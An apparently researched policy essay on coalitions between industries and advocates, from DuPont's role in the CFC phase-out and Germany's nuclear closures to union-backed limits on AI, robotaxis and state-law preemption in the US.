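DuPont disagreed with its allies, the EPA and environmental groups, about the length of the transition. It wanted 20 to 30 years, while they wanted ten. After DuPont had committed itself to substitutes, its executives urged the EPA in 1991 to bring the deadline forward. President George H. W. Bush then moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995.

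Environmental groups kept campaigning against the parts of DuPont's plan they disliked. The company hoped to meet as much as 40% of future demand with HCFCs, which damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. Congress limited HCFCs anyway and ordered an eventual ban on the most widely used one. It also taxed CFCs, taking some of the extra income producers would have earned as the limits made the chemicals scarce. Buchanan and Tullock's theory predicts that businesses will resist such a tax.

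DuPont's new market was also smaller than it had hoped. Instead of waiting for a substitute, electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Andersen and colleagues estimated that only about 15% of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals moved to related fluorine-based substitutes. If those uses made up 15% of the old volume and the substitutes sold at five to ten times the old price, sales would have been 75% to 150% of their former value. Producers may have replaced a poor business with a better one, but the new one was not much larger.

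### The recovery of the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol has lasted 39 years and become much stricter. In 1990 its members replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. By November 2026 the world had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty.

The clearest sign of the limits' effect is the fall in ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica. Their concentration peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the UN World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The latest full UN assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic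 and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole is a noisier measure. WMO (2026) put the greatest ozone shortfall during 2025 at 36.7 million tons, 27% below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributed its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica, which prolongs ozone loss. Ozone concentrations inside the hole were still higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

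Because the Montreal Protocol affected the whole planet, scientists have no comparison case and use models to estimate what would have happened without it. The chemistry is well understood and levels of the chemicals began to fall after the limits took hold, so this evidence is stronger than any available on margarine or genetically modified crops. It establishes the treaty's effect, but not how much DuPont contributed to it. Governments might have agreed on limits even if DuPont had opposed them, though probably later and with weaker terms.

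The treaty does not count ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Some of these chemicals leak, and the exemption now matters more than its drafters expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that these leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

### Substitutes that warm the climate

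The next substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not destroy ozone directly, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, though usually weaker than CFCs. Over a century, a kilogram of the common coolant CFC-12 warms the climate about eight times as much as a kilogram of HFC-134a, which replaced it in car air conditioners, so the switch was better for both the ozone layer and the climate. But by 2016 demand for cooling was growing quickly, and the world's use of HFCs was rising by 10 to 15% a year.

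That October the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by 80 to 85% over the following decades. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) projects that HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050 without the agreement, and that the cuts will avoid 0.1°C of warming by the middle of the century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

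Chemical companies again had a new product ready. Chemours, which split from DuPont in 2015, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in coolants known as HFOs, which warm the climate far less than HFCs. The Intercept (2018) reported that its executives met the head of the EPA in May 2017 and wanted help promoting HFOs and holding off more environmentally friendly options. Industry and environmental groups still worked together to limit HFCs. According to Courthouse News, the air-conditioning trade association joined 35 other organisations from both sides in petitioning the EPA to phase them down.

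The chemical manufacturers allied with advocates have supported ending each generation of chemicals when they had the next one to sell, and have resisted competition from outside their own product lines. Advocates responded by seeking changes to the Montreal Protocol every few years, which was possible because the treaty lets its members tighten limits and add chemicals without negotiating a new one.

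### Fossil-fuel money and the campaigns against nuclear power

Coal and gas companies gain when a nuclear reactor closes, because their power stations replace much of its electricity. Supporters of nuclear power often claim that fossil-fuel companies paid for the campaigns against it, and this is partly true.

Robert O. Anderson, the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield, gave money to help found Friends of the Earth in 1969, and the group soon became a leading opponent of nuclear power. Anderson also gave to other conservation causes, and there is no public evidence that he wanted to stop reactors. The Oil Heat Institute of Long Island, an association of heating-oil dealers, had a clearer motive when it paid for advertisements against the Shoreham nuclear plant, which threatened to supply its members' customers with electric heating. More recently, the American Petroleum Institute's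 Pennsylvania branch joined a coalition against state aid for struggling reactors, openly lobbying against a competitor over subsidies rather than safety.

The most famous gift was aimed at coal rather than nuclear power. Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club, one of America's largest environmental groups, accepted about $26 million from people and subsidiaries connected with Chesapeake Energy, a gas company, mostly from its chief executive, Aubrey McClendon. The money paid for the club's Beyond Coal campaign against coal-fired power stations, the main competitors of gas. The club had opposed new reactors since the 1970s, so the money cannot have caused that policy.

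Burning gas causes far less air pollution than burning coal, so the campaign's aims and the donor's interests overlapped for a while. But Chesapeake was also drilling in communities where Sierra Club members were fighting it. The club's new director, Michael Brune, ended the arrangement in 2010 and said he had turned down a further $30 million. In 2011 the campaign received $50 million from Michael Bloomberg's foundation, which had no commercial interest in the power market. When *Time* revealed the Chesapeake gifts in February 2012, members in gas-drilling areas were angry, and critics still bring up the money whenever the club discusses energy.

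It is doubtful how much Chesapeake's donations hurt the coal industry, and its gas drilling probably did more damage. Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock, in a 2020 article in *The Energy Journal*, attributed 92% of the decline in American coal production between 2008 and 2016 to the falling price of gas relative to coal.

#### Germany

The evidence from Germany is mostly about motives. The Social Democrats voted in 1986 to phase out nuclear power, and many of their voters lived in the coal-mining Ruhr. Gerhard Schröder's government wrote a phase-out into law in 2002. Weeks after he left office in 2005, Schröder agreed to chair the shareholders' committee of Nord Stream, a gas pipeline company controlled by Russia's Gazprom. In 2021 its sister company, Nord Stream 2, committed €20 million to a state foundation for climate protection that was also meant to help finish the second pipeline. This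 commitment shows that a gas company was willing to pay for an environmental label, but it came years after the nuclear phase-out became law.

The Fukushima accident in Japan was the more obvious cause of the final decision. Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' working lives in 2010, and it reversed itself a few months later, after the accident. The big electricity companies owned both reactors and coal plants, and they fought the closures in court. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion in compensation. On the public record, the coal companies benefited from the phase-out without having arranged it, much as Weyerhaeuser benefited from the protection of the spotted owl.

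### The cost of Germany's nuclear closures

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated what the closures cost. They used hourly records from power stations and a machine-learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. Comparing Germany before and after Fukushima would also have captured the effects of changes in fuel prices and demand and the rapid growth of wind and solar power. They then estimated the extra pollution and the deaths it caused, and put a money value on both.

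Coal plants and imports replaced most of the output lost when Germany closed its nuclear plants. The closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

The figures that most people quote are older and higher. A 2019 draft by Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at about $12 billion a year, with over 70% of it due to extra deaths. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeated the draft's figure of 1,100 deaths a year. Dividing the cost of the deaths by their number gives a value of at least $7.6 million per death. A lower value per death would reduce the total cost without changing the number of deaths.

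Between 2010 and 2017 Germany's nuclear output fell by about 64 terawatt-hours, its renewable output rose by more than 100, and its coal output also fell. Defenders of the phase-out therefore object that coal did not replace nuclear power in any ordinary sense. These figures do not rebut the study, which estimates how much further coal output would have fallen if the reactors had kept running beside the new wind and solar plants. A better objection is that Germany might have built fewer of those plants with the reactors still open, because more nuclear electricity would have held down prices and the phase-out gave politicians a reason to pay for renewables. If so, the study overstates the harm, but nobody can measure by how much.

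The other dispute is over accident risk. If a serious accident cost €500 billion, well above the Japanese government's estimates for Fukushima, the closed reactors would have to cause one every 60 to 170 years to justify closure costs of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Germany closed ten reactors between 2011 and 2017, so that is one accident for every 600 to 1,700 years of operation by a single reactor. The world's commercial reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 such years, with two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. German reactors would therefore have had to be several times more dangerous than the world average. Someone who places a very high value on avoiding a contaminated region can still favour closure, but should know roughly how many people the coal smoke kills.

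The evidence is clearer on who profited from Germany's nuclear phase-out than on who lobbied for it. A draft US study found that electricity prices rose and that most producers earned more at customers' expense, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023.

In California, the closure of a nuclear plant benefited gas rather than coal. After the San Onofre plant stopped in 2012 because of faulty steam generators, gas plants replaced most of its output. Davis and Hausman found, in *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure* (2016), that the cost of generating electricity rose by about $350 million and carbon dioxide emissions by about 9 million tons in the first year.

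### New York City's rental registration law

New York State has banned most rentals of whole apartments for fewer than 30 days since 2010, but New York City struggled for years to enforce the ban. Local Law 18, which the City Council passed in December 2021, requires short-term hosts to register with the city and bars Airbnb and similar sites from processing payments for unregistered rentals. Hosts generally have to stay in the home during the rental, and may take no more than two guests. The city began enforcing the law in September 2023.

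A typical mixed coalition supported limits on short-term rentals. Tenant and housing groups wanted apartments to go to residents rather than tourists, while hotel owners and the hotel workers' union wanted tourists to stay in hotels. In 2017 *The New York Times* obtained plans from the American Hotel and Lodging Association for a national campaign against Airbnb, with a regulatory budget of about $5.6 million for the previous year.

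The law reduced short-term rentals. Inside Airbnb, a project that tracks the site's listings, counted about 22,000 short-term listings in the city in August 2023 and fewer than 7,000 in early September. Over the same weeks, listings for stays of 30 days or more rose by about 11,000. Many hosts had evidently changed their minimum stay instead of removing their listings, so perhaps only 4,000 of the roughly 15,000 lost short-term listings left the site.

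The effect on rents was likely to be small, since 15,000 homes are about 0.4% of the city's 3.7 million. *The Effect of Home-Sharing on House Prices and Rents* (Barron, Kung and Proserpio, 2021) compared American neighbourhoods as Airbnb spread, using local tourist appeal and Google searches for the company to separate its effect from other causes of rising rents. It found that a 1% increase in listings raised rents by about 0.018%. If this also holds in reverse, the fall in New York's listings would have lowered rents by 1 or 2%, or $35 to $70 a month on a $3,500 apartment. Airbnb pointed out a year later that rents had kept rising, by about 3%, but they might have risen by 4 or 5% without the law.

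New York hotel prices rose by 7.4% in the first year of Local Law 18, against 2.1% nationally, according to CoStar data published by Airbnb. On a $300 room, the difference is about $16 a night. Airbnb has an interest in blaming the law, and the comparison is crude because it ignores other pressures on prices. The city had also taken over about 16,000 hotel rooms to shelter migrants, and since 2021 developers had needed special permission to build a new hotel almost anywhere in the city, a rule the hotel union had wanted. Even so, some of the increase is very probably due to the law. *The Welfare Effects of Peer Entry* (Farronato and Fradkin, 2022) found that Airbnb hosts held hotel prices down mainly when hotels were nearly full, as New York's often are.

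Hotels thus gained at tourists' expense, with little measurable benefit to tenants. In 2024, Airbnb supported a bill to loosen the rules for owners of one- and two-family houses, and the hotel union opposed it. Some housing advocates might accept such an exemption, since letting out a spare floor of a family house takes few apartments off the market.

### Comparing the partner's product with the restricted one

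In each of these cases, the outcome depended heavily on what customers used instead and how harmful that was.

| Restricted product | Replacement that the partner or beneficiary sells | How the harms compare |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | HFC-134a | No direct ozone damage, and about an eighth of the warming per kilogram |
| Nuclear power | Coal power | About 25 deaths per terawatt-hour from coal, 0.03 from nuclear power |
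| Coal power | Gas power | About 3 deaths per terawatt-hour from gas, 25 from coal |
| Short-term rental of a whole apartment | Hotel room | A hotel room takes no apartment from residents, but costs tourists more |

The death rates, compiled by the research site Our World in Data, count deaths from accidents and air pollution. They are averages for many countries, and German coal plants have better filters than most.

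A restriction reduces total harm only if the old product's harm is greater than the replacement's harm multiplied by the share of use that moves to the replacement. By these averages, closing a German reactor saves lives only if coal replaces less than about 0.1% of its electricity, and coal replaced far more than that. About 15% of CFC uses moved to fluorine-based substitutes with roughly an eighth of the warming effect, so the substitutes would add about 2% of the warming that CFCs would have caused at the same level of use. Growth in air conditioning later made HFCs a serious problem, but the original switch was still very beneficial.

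Whether a restricted technology is safer than its replacement depends on which harms are counted. Anti-nuclear campaigners in the 1980s worried about meltdowns and waste, and by that measure a coal plant was safer. Ozone campaigners chose CFC substitutes mainly for their effect on ozone, and the substitutes happened to be better for the climate too. Advocates have the most influence over the replacement before the restriction passes. Germany's campaigners could have insisted that lignite plants, which burn the dirtiest coal, close before or alongside the reactors. Germany set a legal end date for coal power only in 2020, nine years after it shut the first eight reactors.

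## Performers, drivers and other workers as partners in AI campaigns

In December 2022 digital artists staged a mass protest against AI-generated images on ArtStation, a website where they publish their work, and some reportedly planned to hire a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright rules. Some people who worried that AI might one day cause human extinction wanted to help the artists, because almost any restriction might leave more time to make AI safe. Barnett (2022) advised against helping them in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*.

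Barnett pointed out that AI progress depends mainly on computing power, data and better algorithms. If a law restricts one of them, the others keep improving, and the resulting AI may be easier or harder to control depending on which one is restricted. The artists wanted limits on data. Under the strictest limits, companies could train commercial models only on public domain works, and talking to such a model might feel like talking to somebody from more than 95 years ago. Researchers could also lose data they needed for safety work.

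He worried most that a bad set of rules would be hard to replace with a good one. He preferred to argue for regulation openly, citing the risk of extinction, and expected more chances to do so. But he thought that if very powerful AI was less than five years away, helping friendly groups pass badly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible". Those five years end in December 2027.

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied by suggesting how to decide how strict a limit should be. She guessed that building dangerous AI by brute force, with methods like today's, takes the most computing power and data. Safe AI based on sound theory probably takes less, and unsafe AI based on equally good theory takes the least. The best limit would block the brute-force route and still leave enough for the safe one. A stricter limit would gain time, but if governments then relaxed it gradually, developers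 would have enough for unsafe AI before they had enough for safe AI. Nobody knows what these amounts are, and a limit designed to protect artists' incomes would fall in the right range only by luck.

Other readers thought Barnett had misjudged the politics. One wrote that safety advocates are too small a group to choose which rules a legislature adopts, and will at best have some influence alongside many people with other aims. Others expected campaigns against AI to grow whatever safety advocates did, so they wanted to bring the campaigners workable proposals early. Another reader argued that any rule that cuts AI companies' revenue slows risky research, and may set a legal precedent for other kinds of AI. Barnett answered that he was asking people to be careful, not to refuse all cooperation. He would not endorse funding the artists' lobbyist, for example.

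Some advocates later raised a related concern about what they call conflationary alliances, in which partners campaign under the same term but mean different things by it. "AI safety" can mean secure jobs to a driver and human survival to a researcher. A legislator can then respond to a demand for AI safety by acting on whichever meaning is easiest to meet. Critics of such alliances also argue that politicians would adopt the drastic policies they think necessary, such as an international pause in developing the most advanced models, only if they understood the danger, which a campaign about jobs does not explain.

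By 2026 more advocates wanted a broad movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the field's reliance on experts and private meetings was not working, and that people angry about jobs, surveillance or data centres could provide the missing pressure. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March drew at most a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would address AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that turned up would shape the law.

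The commentator Anton Leicht objected that a movement that took up everybody's concerns would eventually drop the issue of extinction, and that popular demands such as moratoriums on data centres do not necessarily make good policy. He also feared that a badly run movement would damage the field's two main assets, its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation.

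### The Hollywood contracts and replica laws

Film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and actors for 118. Their unions both won limits on AI. Under the writers' contract, studios could not require a writer to use AI, and text from an AI system could not reduce a writer's credit or pay. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a rule requiring studios to get a performer's consent to make a digital replica, describe its intended use and pay for it. For a synthetic performer who resembled nobody in particular, the studio only had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

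These contracts affected one use of AI and did not slow its development. The studios that signed them buy AI systems, and the companies that build the most capable models took no part in the negotiations. Neither contract barred anyone from training a model on existing films and scripts, though the writers' union reserved the right to argue that training on its members' work was illegal. Both contracts ran for less than three years, so the unions had to bargain over AI again in 2026.

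State laws then extended some of this protection beyond union members. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, protects everyone's name, voice and likeness. It also makes a company liable for distributing a tool whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised copies of people, which excludes general-purpose models. California passed two laws the same year. One voids contract terms that let a replica do a performer's work without clearly describing the use, unless a lawyer or union represented the performer. The other requires the estate's consent to use a replica of a dead performer.

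These laws give people a right to control their likeness, which goes some way towards preventing the use of fake sexual images to harass and blackmail people. One of Barnett's critics had argued that this was the worst harm from image generators. Performers and record companies gained the most, as the theory of mixed coalitions would predict. AI developers lost very little, and OpenAI endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on replicas that SAG-AFTRA also wanted. A frontier developer can easily accept a ban on copying a singer's voice because it sells many other things.

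### Copyright as a brake on AI

The artists' main demand would have limited training data, so it most directly tests Barnett's fear. Artists and authors began suing AI companies in 2023. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Two days later another judge in the same court ruled for Meta, but suggested that authors who proved damage to their sales might win.

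Anthropic settled the piracy claim that September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It had to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw any model. Three days before announcing the settlement, it had announced $13 billion of new investment, more than eight times as much.

So far, copyright has raised AI developers' costs more than it has slowed them down. Like other fixed costs, this is easier for a large developer to bear than for a start-up or a university. One reply to Barnett predicted that enforcement could create a market for well-organised training data, and publishers have since sold licences to several AI companies. The artists who protested in 2022 have received much less than book authors, and training on publicly available images continues.

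A court could still require permission for all training, which would revive Barnett's worry about lost data. But as his critics reasonably argued, much of the data most useful for safety work, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, comes from companies that collect it themselves, and copyright would not stop them.

### SB 1047 and the actors' endorsement

California's SB 1047 was the only measure in this group that aimed at the most dangerous models. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers over disasters such as mass casualties. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which published an account from anonymous supporters of the bill, named three co-sponsors. The Center for AI Safety and Encode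 Justice, a youth organisation, were concerned about AI's dangers. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit, wanted a publicly owned computing cluster for academics and others, which the bill included.

SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, the union's letter to Governor Gavin Newsom was mostly about voice copying and jobs, and read as though SAG-AFTRA would support almost any law against AI. A later open letter gave more attention to catastrophic risks. The policy analyst Dean Ball complained that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred of the union's members, some of whom dismissed the idea of catastrophe but backed the bill anyway.

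The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did some of the governor's wealthy allies. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, so it did not slow AI development or limit its use.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Its sponsors had left small developers out because opponents said regulating them would crush innovation. A size threshold can reassure the firms below it, but Newsom also used this one to justify his veto publicly.

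Governor Newsom signed the two replica laws at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047. No public evidence shows that he traded one for the other, though Astral Codex Ten suspected that he had signed several less important AI bills to look tough. After the veto, safety advocates were left with a committee, while the actors had laws protecting their income. The union had asked for no clause in SB 1047, so it lost nothing directly when the bill failed.

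After the veto of SB 1047, some supporters talked of joining with unions and other critics of AI in a much broader bill. Ball called this an "unholy alliance" and urged them to try smaller measures, such as audits or whistleblower protections. Astral Codex Ten was more open to the idea, partly because socialist magazines that had long distrusted the AI safety movement had covered the bill fairly. Fighting large technology companies over the bill had apparently made the advocates more credible on the left. In 2025 California took the more limited approach Ball had favored and adopted SB 53, a narrower transparency law that Anthropic supported.

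### Driverless trucks in California

In 2023 the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sponsored a California bill that would have required a human in every heavy driverless truck for at least five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) reported that highway safety advocates backed the bill, while technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it. The head of the California Labor Federation said that driverless trucks were dangerous and that removing drivers would cost the state a quarter of a million jobs, according to Fortune (2023). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and a nearly identical one a year later.

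Driverless trucks stayed off California's roads throughout, because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already barred autonomous vehicles weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. The bills would have required a human driver by law, so the department could not have dropped the requirement by itself. In his *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy driverless vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. He preferred the department's draft rules, which allowed such trucks in stages, limited them to roads with speed limits of 50 miles an hour or more, and excluded hazardous cargo.

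Newsom also wrote that the bill's supporters had not accepted several rounds of amendments his office offered. If so, the partners may have needed different things. A law that let driverless trucks in slowly, under strict conditions, might have satisfied the road-safety groups, but drivers would still have lost their jobs, so the union had good reason to insist on a human in the cab.

The California DMV adopted its final rules on 28 April 2026, lifting the weight limit (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The Teamsters called the rules "reckless" and complained that the department was making major policy behind closed doors (Safety+Health, *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks*). In August the union sued over the procedure used to adopt the rules (NEFI, *Teamsters Sue To Clock California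 Autonomous Vehicles Rules For Heavy Duty Trucks*, 2026). Within days, Aurora and Kodiak received the first test permits (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).

The old weight limit restricted one use of AI for years, but the Teamsters had not secured it and were unable to preserve it. A court could still make the department start again, which would delay the trucks without deciding whether they are safe.

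### Robotaxis in New York and Boston

Drivers did much better against robotaxis. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities by June 2026. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed letting companies apply to run driverless services, but only outside New York City. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers, unions and transit workers opposed the plan. She withdrew it on 19 February, and Insurance Journal's *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that "the support was not there".

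Waymo also had a permit, which expired on 31 March, to test eight cars in New York City with a specialist at the wheel. A spokesperson for the city's transport department said that public safety was its top priority for testing, and that any policy decisions would "center workers and their well-being", according to West Side Spirit's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire*. These two aims can conflict if a driverless car crashes less often than a taxi.

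The best local evidence suggests that Waymo's robotaxis are safer than New York's taxis and other hired cars. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College, led by the former traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, reported the opposite, but they retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious flaws. Their revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer crashes causing injury over the same distance, and 87% fewer causing serious injury or death (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). Schwartz, a former taxi driver and a leading sceptic, now expects robotaxis to become clearly safer than professional drivers. He still worries that other companies entering the market might not follow speed limits as carefully as Waymo.

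If the revised figures hold for New York's streets, keeping Waymo out will leave passengers and pedestrians worse off, because human-driven cars would be more dangerous, as the replacements for nuclear power were in Germany. Drivers also have a serious case: Bhairavi Desai, president of the Taxi Workers Alliance, told Nessen that driverless cars threaten the existence of the job, and asked what would happen to the drivers and their families. Someone could reasonably support a slower introduction on those grounds, but should defend it as protection for workers rather than as a safety measure.

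*Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that Waymo spent $1.1 million lobbying New York state officials in the first half of 2026, while Uber and a group it funds spent $13.8 million on an insurance overhaul and got most of it. The two companies were lobbying on different issues, so the comparison cannot show that more money would have saved the robotaxi plan. The drivers also had the easier task, since they only had to prevent a decision, as did European opponents of genetically modified crops. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) describes a new campaign group that Waymo backed in September, which makes its case in terms of traffic safety and includes several well-known former officials. Waymo has evidently decided that it needs a moral case as well as lobbying.

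The Massachusetts governor's economic development bill was to include a clause allowing driverless ride services. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, reported that the clause was dropped in the spring after the state's economic development secretary met with labour leaders. The App Drivers Union, which took part in the meeting, represents more than 70,000 people who drive for services such as Uber. In October, drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in the Boston area, and several groups testified about economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

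Minneapolis considered a different rule, which would require a human "safety monitor" in every robotaxi. The draft also required that the monitor earn at least a minimum wage (Rogelberg 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). The wage requirement suggests a purpose beyond safety, since the monitor's pay makes little difference to how safely the car drives. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, judged that protecting drivers' jobs was a bigger motive than safety.

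California imposed a narrower limit in November 2026 when it banned Waymo from freeways, and the company withdrew its cars from freeways across the country, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). Such a ban does little for taxi drivers, because robotaxis can still compete with them on city streets.

Limits on robotaxis restrict one use of AI and hardly affect the rest of the industry, even through lost revenue. If a Waymo ride brings in about $20, the company's 500,000 rides a week are worth roughly $520 million a year, or just over a tenth of one percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue of more than $400 billion. Closing the whole service would barely affect what Google can spend on its most capable models.

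### How Barnett's prediction has held up

Barnett was right that workers' rules would mostly fail to address the dangers that concerned him. By December 2026, none of the contracts, replica laws or limits on driverless vehicles controlled how a company trained or tested its most capable models.

His fear that bad rules would shut out better ones has not come true so far. The Hollywood contracts expired, the replica laws do not conflict with a law on dangerous models, and the copyright cases ended in payments rather than a shortage of data. California passed SB 53 with the replica laws already in force. Congress could still create the problem by passing a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones, but artists and drivers would not be to blame.

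The people who replied that advocates should join early have less evidence than they might seem to. The unions won the Hollywood contracts and blocked the robotaxi plans without help from people worried about extinction, so these campaigns do not show whether early involvement would have improved the terms. For SB 1047, safety advocates helped write the bill first and then asked a union to support it, and the text stayed aimed at the most dangerous models. That approach avoided Barnett's objection, but the governor vetoed the bill despite the union's support. This is only one bill, and a different governor might have signed it.

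Advocates who want workers to slow dangerous AI research would need the support of the people who do it. *Unions for AI safety?* proposed a union of AI engineers, who are hard to replace and could strike at several companies at once to demand a pause, and argued that unions have a strong record of improving safety in other industries. Its critics doubted that AI engineers would want to go slower, since some own shares in their companies and some had left Google because they found it too cautious. One critic added that workers usually organise over dangers to themselves, and much less often over harms to outsiders such as air pollution, and that companies might stop hiring people who seemed likely to slow them down. The essay's defenders answered that a company that has to bargain with a union would probably be more careful than one that doesn't, even if its engineers were no more cautious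 than its managers. That may be true of working conditions, but the argument is weaker when the engineers' pay depends on releasing the next model quickly.

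## Left-right coalitions against federal preemption and data centres

The actors' and drivers' unions fought over particular uses of AI. In 2025 other unions joined a much wider alliance to defend American states' power to regulate AI. It won easily in the Senate, and some of its members have since tried to build a permanent movement. Another alliance of left and right has formed against data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models.

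### The ten-year freeze on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped the states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. Few people had noticed it. Woolf writes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that opposition only really grew after the House vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a far-right Republican from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the clause.

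The opponents wanted different things. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped to pass a law protecting children from AI, and her legislature would not meet again for two years. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders that they supported the rest of the bill and Trump's ambition for American dominance in AI, but wanted to keep their states' power to protect their citizens. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also objected. So did union leaders, left-wing senators such as Bernie Sanders, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, who did not want "tech bros" to go unregulated for a decade. Safety groups hoped the states would pass laws on the most capable models, which Congress showed no sign of doing.

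The music industry had the clearest commercial stake, because the freeze threatened Tennessee's ELVIS Act on copied voices.

A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could pass it without Democratic votes. They held 53 seats and the vice president could break a tie, so four Republican defectors could defeat the freeze. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin opposed it. Ted Cruz of Texas, who strongly backed the freeze, then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The compromise cut the freeze to five years and exempted some laws, including those on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided they did not burden AI too heavily.

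The compromise would have given the music industry much of what it wanted and safety advocates nothing. It collapsed within about a day, after Bannon and others complained angrily to Blackburn's office. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed removing the freeze altogether, and on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 to one.

That margin makes the alliance look stronger than it was. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan lobby group, told Woolf that everyone realised the freeze didn't have enough votes to pass. Its supporters then had nothing to gain by voting for it, and Cruz voted to remove it. The outcome had depended on a handful of Republican senators.

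### Audits in exchange for preemption

Republicans tried again that autumn, when Trump called for one federal standard and his allies sought to add preemption to the annual defence bill. They dropped the idea in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so he still needed Congress to override them. Early in 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to override state laws that imposed "undue burdens", according to National Law Review.

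The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed out that a freeze would need 60 votes in the Senate outside a budget bill. Preemption therefore needed some Democratic votes, and Democrats could ask for something in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 freeze, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities.

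Their draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared on 4 June and would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that penalties could reach $1 million a day.

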